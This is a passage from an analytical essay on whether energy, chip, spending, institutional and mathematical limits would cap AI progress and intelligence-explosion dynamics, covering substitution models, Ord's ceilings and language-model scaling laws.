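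Gietelink Oldenziel, who calls himself a layman, was at first sympathetic but came to think that Cannell's model of wires is probably invalid. Cannell's argument fails as thermodynamics, but it may not be far off as an estimate of what ordinary chips can achieve. His one or two orders of magnitude overlaps with the silicon estimate's factor of 50 to 1,000, which was co-authored by Ege Erdil, one of the prize's four winners.

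### What a hardware limit would mean for capability

If Cannell is right about conventional chips, Forethought's estimate of 23 orders of magnitude of headroom on Earth would lose about four of the six orders it assigns to better chips. If chips never improved again, it would lose all six, leaving 17. Those 17 come from better software and from running more chips on more energy, neither of which depends on how efficient a chip can become.

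Cannell himself expects the consequences to be enormous. He estimates that if we understood how the brain learns, about 1,000 GPUs could train and run 1,000 brain-sized agents, with each agent using a kilowatt or less. Existing power supplies could then support billions of them. SemiAnalysis forecast in October 2026 that data centres would add 50 gigawatts in 2027, enough for 50 million agents at one kilowatt each.

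Poor energy efficiency would not necessarily make such agents expensive to run either. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* imagined a server that matches a human brain but uses 1,000 times as much power. It would draw 10 to 20 kilowatts, which costs one or two dollars an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

A limit on operations per joule also doesn't determine how many operations a task requires. In the discussion under the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, one reader objected that the firing of a synapse and a floating-point operation are not comparable units. We know exactly what a chip accomplishes with a million multiplications, but nobody knows how few multiplications could do the work of a million synapses. A better algorithm might greatly reduce the number needed.

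Cannell's argument does challenge the idea that an AI could go from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within hours or days, which he describes as his target in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. Without large gains in chip efficiency, the AI would need either much better software or many more chips. When a critic suggested making more GPUs, Cannell answered that NVIDIA did not yet make a million of its best chips in a year, and that even a tenfold increase would take time. Fifty gigawatts is enough to power tens of millions of chips at one or two kilowatts each, so the tenfold increase has largely happened, but it took years of construction.

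## The view that money, chips and human institutions run short first

Construction on that scale also takes a lot of money. People who expect slow institutions or a shortage of money or chips to hold AI back first can still accept that chips could become far more efficient and that machines could far surpass brains.

### How long spending can keep growing

Three trends drive the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute: compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms add a threefold gain. Genewein and colleagues trace the first trend back six decades and the other two back one decade. Spending has the most obvious ceiling, because nobody can spend more than the world produces.

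EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that nine large American and Chinese cloud providers will put $957 billion into buildings and equipment in 2026. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion for the same year, which is 132 times as much. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year, it would match the world economy after

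ln 132 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 5.3 years

Growth in the world economy would postpone that date by about three months. Some of the $957 billion has nothing to do with AI, but excluding even half of it would delay the date by only nine months. The world also has to pay for food, housing and everything else, so the trend must break well before then. If it continued, spending would reach a tenth of world output in under three years.

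Spending may already be growing more slowly than 2.5-fold a year. TrendForce's figures imply growth of 2.06-fold in 2026 and at least 1.57-fold in 2027. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the same four companies' total for 2026 at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the 2024 total, or about 1.7-fold growth a year. These totals include more than AI hardware, so spending on AI alone may be growing faster. At 1.57-fold a year, spending would take 11 years to match the world economy instead of five.

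Forethought's estimate leaves room to increase compute by five orders of magnitude by running more chips on Earth. At 2026 prices, raising yearly purchases that much would cost about 760 times what the world produces in a year. An increase of only 132 times, or 2.1 orders of magnitude, would use up all of world output. Money would limit growth long before sunlight did, unless compute became much cheaper or the economy much larger.

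Progress would continue after spending levelled off, because better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 1.5 × 3, or 4.5, each year. Genewein and colleagues round this down to four and apply it to the cost of running a fixed task, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Over a decade, fourfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by about a million, compared with ten billion for tenfold growth. If Dettmers is right that chips have nearly stopped improving, even fourfold growth is too optimistic, and only the gains from algorithms would remain.

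Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, concludes that scaling can continue only if efficiency keeps doubling. When developers train a language model on more compute, the avoidable part of its prediction error falls in inverse proportion to a small power of the compute. At constant efficiency, raising spending from its 2026 level to the whole output of the world would buy 132 times as much compute. With the exponent of 0.063 that Lu uses as an illustration, that would reduce the avoidable error by only about 26 per cent.

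### Whether customers and investors will pay

Spending can also stall well below the size of the economy if it doesn't earn enough. Fitzgerald calculates that the same four companies had a combined $62 billion left after running costs and capital spending in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. This free cash flow was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter.

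Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Amazon fell in late October, partly because of AI spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares lost almost 13 per cent in a day, which wiped out $500 billion of market value and was the worst trading day in the company's history. Amazon's shares dropped about 7 per cent after its results the same day, while Microsoft's rose. Alphabet and Amazon had also missed their earnings forecasts, and Google's search business was growing more slowly.

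Microsoft's chief financial officer said that customers still wanted more computing than the company could supply. Even so, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. At least in that quarter, late deliveries limited Microsoft more than a lack of money did.

How much the industry can afford to spend depends on how much AI earns. According to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), strategists at Goldman Sachs expect the five largest US cloud companies to spend $1.2 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2027, and estimate that they will need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even. The break-even estimate looks low. About 65 per cent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. If the $1.2 trillion were divided the same way, replacing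 the equipment bought in that one year would cost an average of $130 billion a year. After three years of spending at that rate, the replacement cost would be $390 billion a year.

Even so, at Goldman's ratio, spending a tenth of world output would require only about $3 trillion a year in revenue, or 2.5 per cent of that output. AI could earn that much if it did a large share of the world's office work, but probably not if it mostly answered questions. The financial limit therefore depends on how capable AI becomes, which makes it hard to predict from spending alone.

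*But won't we run out of data*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that shortages of money, power or data would only slow AI down. Earlier collapses in AI funding happened because governments were paying and saw no results, whereas AI now attracts private investment and paying customers. Humans also show that general intelligence can run on about 100 watts. On this argument, a shortage lasts only until somebody invents a method that needs less of the scarce resource. But the human example doesn't show how long that will take, and private investors can lose patience too.

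### When one input cannot replace another

More money for one input may achieve little if another input stays scarce. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity production function. For research that uses compute K and labour L in equal shares, output is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the exponent ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is −1, this simplifies to

Y = 2KL ÷ (K + L)

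Suppose K and L both start at 1, so Y is also 1. Ten times as much compute with the same labour raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Unlimited compute would at most double output. The two inputs enter the formula in the same way, so unlimited labour with fixed compute would also at most double output.

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), expresses the same property as a response to prices. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, firms use σ per cent more compute per worker. Inputs with an elasticity below one are complements, and a shortage of either puts a ceiling on output. The height of that ceiling varies enormously:

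| Exponent ρ | Elasticity σ | Greatest possible increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.2 | 1.2-fold |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2-fold |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 16-fold |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | about 1,000-fold |
| 0 | 1 | no ceiling |

Two inputs can therefore be complements without a shortage of one soon stopping progress. Elasticities of 0.9 and 0.2 both imply a ceiling, but only the second would matter much in practice.

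### Whether AI research can outrun its supply of compute

The answer matters most for AI research, because AI systems increasingly do that research. If they could replace human researchers, the supply of labour might grow very quickly while the number of chips stayed almost fixed. Each improvement in algorithms might then speed up the next without any new hardware. This is called a software-only intelligence explosion.

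Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the quality of algorithms, A, as growing at the rate

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

F combines research compute and labour with a constant elasticity of substitution. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next improvement, λ accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work at once, and θ is a constant. Once AI systems do the research, better algorithms let the same hardware run more of them, so labour L grows with the level of algorithms A. If the elasticity is above one, F keeps growing too, and an explosion occurs when φ + λ is greater than 1. If the elasticity is below one, fixed compute puts a ceiling on F, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have set off an explosion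 without AI.

The elasticity estimates are based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. The second model assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the latest AI systems, so the compute needed for each experiment rises as the systems grow. It gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

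Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of experiments at the scale of the latest systems never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate drops to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. That makes the inputs complements, though with equal shares the ceiling would still be more than 300 times the starting output.

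The ceiling can also rise over time. In the example with an exponent of −1, output can increase at most by a factor of one divided by the scarce input's share. If AI took over tasks that only humans could do, so that the human share fell from a half to a tenth, the ceiling would rise from 2 to 10. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes gains in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only humans can do, from gains in efficiency, which let the same chips do more of the research that AI can already do. When tasks are complements, gains in efficiency alone eventually run into the ceiling.

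In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the model beyond software. Research in one sector raises productivity in others, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors produce a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The finding depends heavily on that condition, and no measurement yet shows that automation will meet it.

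Economic growth may thus relieve the shortage of money that would otherwise stop the process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise includes the possibilities that a need for humans, compute or data breaks the loop and that higher output pays for more compute. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50 per cent. The figures are about 65 per cent for better chip technology alone and 80 per cent for growth in chip production alone. These are judgements, but they fit the view that a fixed supply of chips would hinder progress more than a supply that can grow.

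### Whether ideas become too expensive to find

Research often becomes more expensive as a field matures, because people make the easy discoveries first. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. The number of researchers therefore grew by about 7 per cent a year over four decades. The industry could afford that growth for a long time, but no field can keep adding human researchers forever.

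Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers would be much easier to add. Training a human scientist takes years, but a company could run 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the cost of running 18 times as many artificial researchers would fall to the original level in a little over a year. Part of that growth comes from higher spending, and without it the fall would take about two years, still far less than the four decades over which chipmakers expanded their research staff.

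The reply works best if thinking is what research lacks. Chips that run extra AI researchers can't run experiments at the same time, so a company that moved chips from experiments to researchers might gain little. The AI systems also have to be good enough to replace researchers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report their first tests of leading AI agents on open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on such work and on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has advanced quickly. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

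### How fast organisations can change

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. But they argue that the pace of society's transformation will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by progress in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a related case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

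Their example is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test in trials, an AI that discovered drugs instantly would only cut the total from twelve years to eight. A far more intelligent AI would do no better unless it also shortened the trials.

Kapoor and colleagues treat such an obstacle as a starting point for reform. Regulators could change the rules for trials, and simulations might replace some tests. Unlike Landauer's limit, the eight years are partly a choice, and institutions could shorten them if AI produced enough promising drugs to make the delay intolerable. They could also refuse. Kapoor and colleagues describe similar resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

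Cloud computing sales give a rough idea of how quickly businesses are adopting AI, since many rent cloud services to run it. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose by 48 per cent, according to Chittum. This is very fast growth for such large businesses. But a firm can rent computing power long before it reorganises its work, so these figures don't contradict Kapoor and colleagues. They do suggest that AI companies are still finding customers, even though organisations are slow to change.

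The argument is also much stronger for society than for a single organisation. A hospital has to satisfy regulators before using a new treatment, but an AI company can use its own models for research as soon as they work. Slow adoption elsewhere would reduce the company's income but would not directly prevent its systems from becoming more capable.

### Deliberate slowdown

Governments or companies could also decide to hold AI back. Genewein and colleagues list misuse, accidents, military or political abuse, and a public backlash against social harm as possible reasons. They add that commercial pressure and competition between countries might override such efforts, particularly without effective international enforcement. Kapoor and colleagues think slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Investors may also have to account for a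 deliberate slowdown. Fitzgerald expects the four big spenders to reach a combined trillion dollars in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market".

A slowdown could take effect at any level of technology, since it doesn't depend on anything running out. To work, it would have to cover every leading developer, or the others would carry on. It would also have to limit the right input. If a treaty froze the number of operations allowed for training while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would still grow tenfold in about two years. To keep effective compute constant, the treaty would have to cut the permitted operations by two-thirds every year. Whitfill and Wu's second model implies that algorithms would improve more slowly without larger experiments, which would make a freeze more effective, but their first model suggests that researchers could largely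 work around the freeze.

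## The view that the limits still set ceilings that matter

Governments can lift a freeze on training and investors can return, but physical limits are permanent. On this view, even very distant limits matter because they determine where AI progress ends, how soon it could reach that point and how much capability it can produce on the way.

Much of the case for distant limits, though not all of it, is open to the objection that it describes only an end state. A company deciding what to train next year gains little from knowing where growth will stop in the 2040s.

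### Why runaway growth has to stop

Many models of self-improving AI make the rate of progress depend on the capability already reached, A:

dA/dt = kA^p

If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is greater than 1, A reaches infinity on a particular date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), gives an example that goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose artificial researchers work on making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. After four years they have completed infinitely many doublings.

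Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Something has to stop the process, and in Solomonoff's example only the stopping point determines how far it goes. Twelve orders of magnitude is about 40 doublings, and 23 is about 76. The researchers would finish the 40th doubling a ten-thousandth of a second before the four years were up, and the next 36 in the time remaining. The model can't be used to choose between these outcomes unless somebody adds a ceiling to it.

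Ord's standard way of adding one is the equation for logistic growth, which produces an S-shaped curve:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling. When A is 1 per cent of K, the growth rate is only 1 per cent lower than it would be without a ceiling. At half of K the growth rate has halved, and at K growth stops. So if the ceiling is 12 orders of magnitude away, growth looks almost perfectly exponential for the first ten. This supports the reply, because nobody could tell from present growth whether K was 10¹² or 10²³ times the current level.

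But progress might stop much sooner. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

1. Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to learn about the world, and can lose a game that is unfairly balanced against it.
2. Resources limit how much intelligence anyone can build. Our solar system has one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
3. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
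4. The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm.
5. Training data contain little about some subjects, especially knowledge that people don't put into words.
6. The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stop it before any of the other limits do.

Ord objects that people sometimes assume an intelligence explosion would stop only at the first of these ceilings, and so treat the resulting system as omniscient or perfectly rational. If the explosion stopped at the fifth, the system might be brilliant at mathematics and poor at subjects with little data. Explosions that began with different AIs might also end at different levels. This matters to anyone now planning defences against such a system. But the last four ceilings are not limits of nature, and a new kind of chip or algorithm could raise some of them.

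Ord also expects a limit on how fast AI can improve. Ord calls the time an AI takes to produce an improved successor the generation time. Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord considers that highly unlikely, since designing a better training process takes months and replacing today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. If the generation time stops falling, growth may settle into a fast exponential and level off later. In Solomonoff's example, if each doubling took at least a week, going from 12 orders of magnitude to 23 would take about eight months instead of a fraction of a second.

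Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use a data centre's power, memory and bandwidth to derive limits on the rate of improvement, and show when these limits rule out infinite growth by a fixed date. This is a weak guarantee, because a system that became ten times better every day would also satisfy it. Their proposal that operators cap power is more useful for present decisions, but such a cap works because people set it low, not because of the far higher physical limit.

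### How a distant ceiling could affect progress now

In the logistic model, a distant ceiling has almost no effect until growth gets close to it, but this result depends on the equation, and others behave differently. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares how much each improvement speeds up later research, g, with how quickly research becomes harder, σ. The ratio g/σ works like the reproduction number of an epidemic: each improvement leads to larger ones if the ratio is above 1, and its effects die away if the ratio is below 1.

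Burtsev measures capability, x, by the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. In the simplest version of the model, research becomes harder as x approaches a frontier X, and the ratio is

R = g(X − x)/β

where β describes how steeply research productivity falls near the frontier. Self-amplification therefore ends before AI reaches the frontier. Burtsev's reference scenarios set X at 1 and β at 2, and place human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, purely for illustration. With those values and a constant g of 10, R stays above 1 until superintelligence arrives. With a g of 4, it falls to 1 just as AI reaches the human level. Progress would continue after that, but improvements would no longer build on each other in the same way.

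In the formula, the distance to the frontier also affects R from the start, contrary to the objection that limits describe only an end state. When x is 0, R equals gX/β, so doubling the distance with nothing else changed would double R. An R of 0.7 would become 1.4, and improvements that would have died away would amplify instead. The distance to the frontier could therefore determine whether an intelligence explosion begins at all.

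This result depends on the shape Burtsev chose for the frontier, and nobody has measured that shape. The frontier is also specific to a research paradigm, and Burtsev notes that a major scientific advance could extend it. The model shows how a distant limit could matter now, but it doesn't show that Landauer's limit does.

### Why software must stop improving on fixed hardware

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* points out that a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of programs. For any measure of performance, at least one of those programs must be at least as good as all the others. Once researchers have found it, they can't improve the software further without more or better hardware. This argument for a ceiling on software requires no assumptions about the shape of a curve.

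The argument doesn't depend on what intelligence is or how people write programs. Adding more chips raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it, because the Bekenstein bound limits how much information any machine of a given size and energy can hold.

Taken alone, this argument concerns only an end state, and it gives almost no indication of how high the ceiling is. A memory of n bits can hold 2ⁿ different patterns, which for a single kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, is about 10²⁴⁰⁸. We can know that the number of programs is finite without knowing whether the best one is slightly or vastly better than today's.

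The argument has more practical force when combined with a measure of how quickly research becomes harder. Forethought defines r as the number of times software effectiveness doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If r is 3, each doubling of effectiveness takes 63 per cent as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each takes 35 per cent longer. The best possible program cannot be improved, so r must be zero there. Any acceleration therefore has to end before software reaches that limit, when r falls to 1.

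Forethought concludes that the further away the limit is when AI first automates its own research, the more likely r is to be above 1 then. Burtsev's model has the same kind of effect. The distance is worth estimating now because it affects how likely a sudden acceleration is. Even with a low limit, though, progress could be fast. If the first doubling took a month and r was 0.7, software would still become about 30 times more effective in ten months.

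### How many years the headroom would last

Exponential growth can use up a factor of 10²³ within a working lifetime. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the 12 orders of magnitude available from better software would last 12 years, the total of 23 available on Earth would last 23, and the total of 32 available with all the sun's output would last 32. Forethought has also published an estimate of 13 for software, which would add a year to each figure. It made its estimates in early 2025, so any forecast that extends tenfold annual growth to 2050 goes beyond what Forethought thinks Earth's energy supply can support.

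The rate could be higher. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold. That rate, combined with their figures for hardware and spending, would use up 23 orders of magnitude in 17 years. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) say automated research and production could conceivably double effective compute about once a day eventually. At that pace, 23 orders of magnitude would last 76 days. They describe this as a theoretical maximum and not a forecast. Reaching it would require far shorter delays than today, when training a leading model takes about three months and building a chip factory takes years.

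There are better reasons to expect a lower rate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), compute, data and algorithms could keep growing exponentially until about 2030, but experts disagree about what happens after that. If spending levelled off, as it must before it outgrows the world economy, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year, and the 18 orders of magnitude from better software and chips would last 30 years.

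The conversion also treats all the headroom as a single total, although growth comes from several sources at different rates. At recent rates, the room for more chips on Earth would run out decades before the room for more efficient chips. Total growth would slow as each source ran out, so the last of the 23 orders of magnitude would take much longer than the first.

The calculation puts the end of the trend close enough to matter for long-term forecasts. But it has little bearing on decisions this decade, because the trend would probably break for other reasons before it reached physical limits.

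### How many GPT-sized steps the headroom contains

The number of years that growth could last doesn't measure how much better AI would become. If returns are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of capability, so the remaining room for growth can be expressed as a number of improvements of a size already seen.

One such improvement is the step from OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-4, released in 2023. GPT-2's writing often lost coherence within a page, while GPT-4 could pass professional exams. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) puts their training compute at 4 × 10²¹ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 5,000-fold increase (3.7 orders of magnitude). If algorithms improved threefold a year for four years, they contributed another factor of 81 (1.9 orders of magnitude), for a total increase of about 5.6 orders of magnitude in effective compute.

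| Source of headroom | Orders of magnitude | Steps as large as GPT-2 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 2.1 |
| Software, better chips and more chips on Earth | 23 | 4.1 |
| The same, with all the sun's output | 32 | 5.7 |

Davidson and colleagues get a similar result by assuming that each new GPT generation takes a thousandfold increase in effective compute. They count about four generations from software, two from chip technology and two to five from chip production, or eight to eleven in total. GPT-2 to GPT-4 was two generations, so the total is equivalent to four to five and a half jumps of that size.

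These figures are the best argument for taking distant limits seriously. If returns are logarithmic, even capturing all the sun's output, a billionfold increase in energy, would add only 1.6 steps.

The result doesn't depend much on the rate of algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, which would make each step between 4.9 and 6.8 orders of magnitude. Headroom of 23 orders of magnitude would then contain 3.4 to 4.7 steps.

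The assumption of logarithmic returns matters far more, and it has to hold over an enormously wider range than anyone has observed. If capability grew in proportion to effective compute instead, counting orders of magnitude would make no sense, because each would add ten times as much capability as the last. A new way of learning could also get more from each tenfold increase in compute. Forethought argues that better algorithms have so far reduced the compute needed for a given result without reducing how steeply that requirement rises with quality. But people develop general intelligence without reading the entire internet, which suggests that a method with better returns is possible.

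Equal steps may also have very unequal consequences. At tenfold growth a year, the period from GPT-4's release to the end of 2026 covers less than four orders of magnitude, or about two-thirds of a step. In that time, according to Genewein and colleagues, AI became able to solve an open problem about the equations of fluid flow and to find nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Four steps would be about six times that distance. A small number of steps could therefore change the world substantially, though whether even one would be enough to overpower a rival is a separate question.

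Even if only four steps remain, a developer choosing next year's budget would notice the poor returns long before reaching the ceiling. With logarithmic returns, ten times as much compute adds less than a fifth of a step, whether the limit is 12 or 32 orders of magnitude away.

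## How much capability more compute has bought in language models

Nobody can measure capability directly, so the case for logarithmic returns relies on narrower measurements. The best studied is how well a language model predicts text, which researchers have tracked over many orders of magnitude of compute.

Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that followed. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 per cent, and a loss of 2 to about 14 per cent, so a lower loss means better prediction.

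### The first scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that if developers choose the best model size for their budget, the loss L falls with compute C as

L ∝ C^−0.05

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute divides the loss by the same factor, 10^0.05, or about 1.12. That lowers the loss by 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

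The relation held over eight orders of magnitude. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the law's influence to this regularity rather than to the size of the exponent, because developers could use cheap small models to predict how well an expensive large one would perform. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten before the loss reached zero, but they saw no sign of this in their data, and their formula does not include a minimum loss above zero.

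### Adding a floor

No model can predict text perfectly, because most sentences could continue in several ways. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore included a constant when they fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs at DeepMind:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term, 1.69, is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from its limited training. People call this formula the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built to test its conclusions. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same amount of compute.

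Training takes about 6ND operations. If a developer divides them between size and data in the best way, the error above the floor falls as C^−γ, where

γ = (0.34 × 0.28) ÷ (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154

Halving that error takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times as much compute.

Later work lowered the figure. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected fit has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, so halving the error above the floor takes about 49 times as much compute. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that this error falls with the cube root of both model size and data. Each grows as the square root of compute, so the error falls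 with the sixth root, and halving it takes 2⁶, or 64, times as much compute.

### Why a million and ninety are both right

A million and 90 look like a huge disagreement about how well scaling works, but they describe different quantities. The first is the cost of halving the whole loss, and the second is the cost of halving only the part above the floor. Suppose the floor is 1.8, a small model has a loss of 3.0, and every 49-fold increase in compute halves the excess:

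| Compute | Error above the floor | Total loss | Exponent implied by the last step if there were no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 3.0 | – |
| 49 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.057 |
| 2,400 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.034 |
| 118,000 | 0.15 | 1.95 | 0.019 |

Fitting only the first two rows, with no floor, gives an exponent close to Kaplan's. Later rows give progressively smaller exponents, although the error above the floor keeps falling at the same rate. The total loss can never halve, because half of it would be 1.5, which is below the floor. The older law is therefore too optimistic for large models, even though its figure of a million looks much worse than 90.

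Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, checked this explanation by using the corrected Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models in the size range Kaplan's team had used. Like Kaplan's team, they left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, because these make up a large share of a small model. Fitting a law without a floor to the simulated results gave an exponent of 0.069, compared with the 0.057 they quote from the earlier study. A survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds that nearly all studies that leave out the floor report a similar exponent, about 0.05. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that leaving out the floor changes the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two in real models.

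How far these laws extrapolate is less clear. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of code from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, an extrapolation of four orders of magnitude. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula becomes less accurate as the gap between the small models and the large one widens. If Liu and Gore's exponent held for all 23 orders of magnitude of headroom on Earth, the error above the floor would fall by a factor of about 6,800. No experiment has tested anything close to that range, and nobody knows what a model with so little avoidable error could do.

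### Ord's scaling paradox

These returns look very poor by the standards of computer science. In *The Scaling Paradox*, Toby Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so under Kaplan's law the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the compute needed to solve it grows as a fixed power of its size, but that power is rarely higher than three.

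Counting only the error above the floor reduces the power from 20 to about six, which still means poor returns. Ord also notices that the Chinchilla curve bends on a chart where a power law would be straight, and concludes that returns are even worse than a power law. That is correct for the total loss, but a floor produces such a bend, so the bend doesn't show that progress on the avoidable error is slowing.

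Yet AI improved very quickly while the scaling laws held. Ord attributes this partly to how much room spending had to grow. When the laws appeared, a big company could still afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it. Leading developers have roughly quadrupled their training compute each year, so AI has improved quickly despite gaining little from each additional operation.

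A system's value may also rise much faster than its score. Training compute grew about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By the Chinchilla law, each increase was roughly enough to halve the avoidable error, assuming each model used its compute well. GPT-4 was far more useful than GPT-2, though by this estimate the avoidable error had only halved twice.

For value per unit of compute to stay constant, a model's value would have to rise 50- to 90-fold each time its avoidable error halved. Ord thinks financial returns could grow that much or more, particularly if AI replaces a large share of human labour. A reader in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* pointed out that if a worker earns a constant hourly wage, a system that can do tasks twice as long is worth only twice as much per task, which would not cover a cost that more than doubled. The reader thought this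 reasoning too simple and asked whether anyone had evidence on how value changes with capability. The growth in AI revenue suggests that customers value the improvements, but it doesn't show how much a given gain in capability is worth.

### From prediction error to test scores

Tests of what models can do are closer to capability than loss is, but most are useful for only a year or two before models score near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. They assumed that each score follows an S-shaped curve:

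score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the difficulty of the test, and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores together. The fit gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65.

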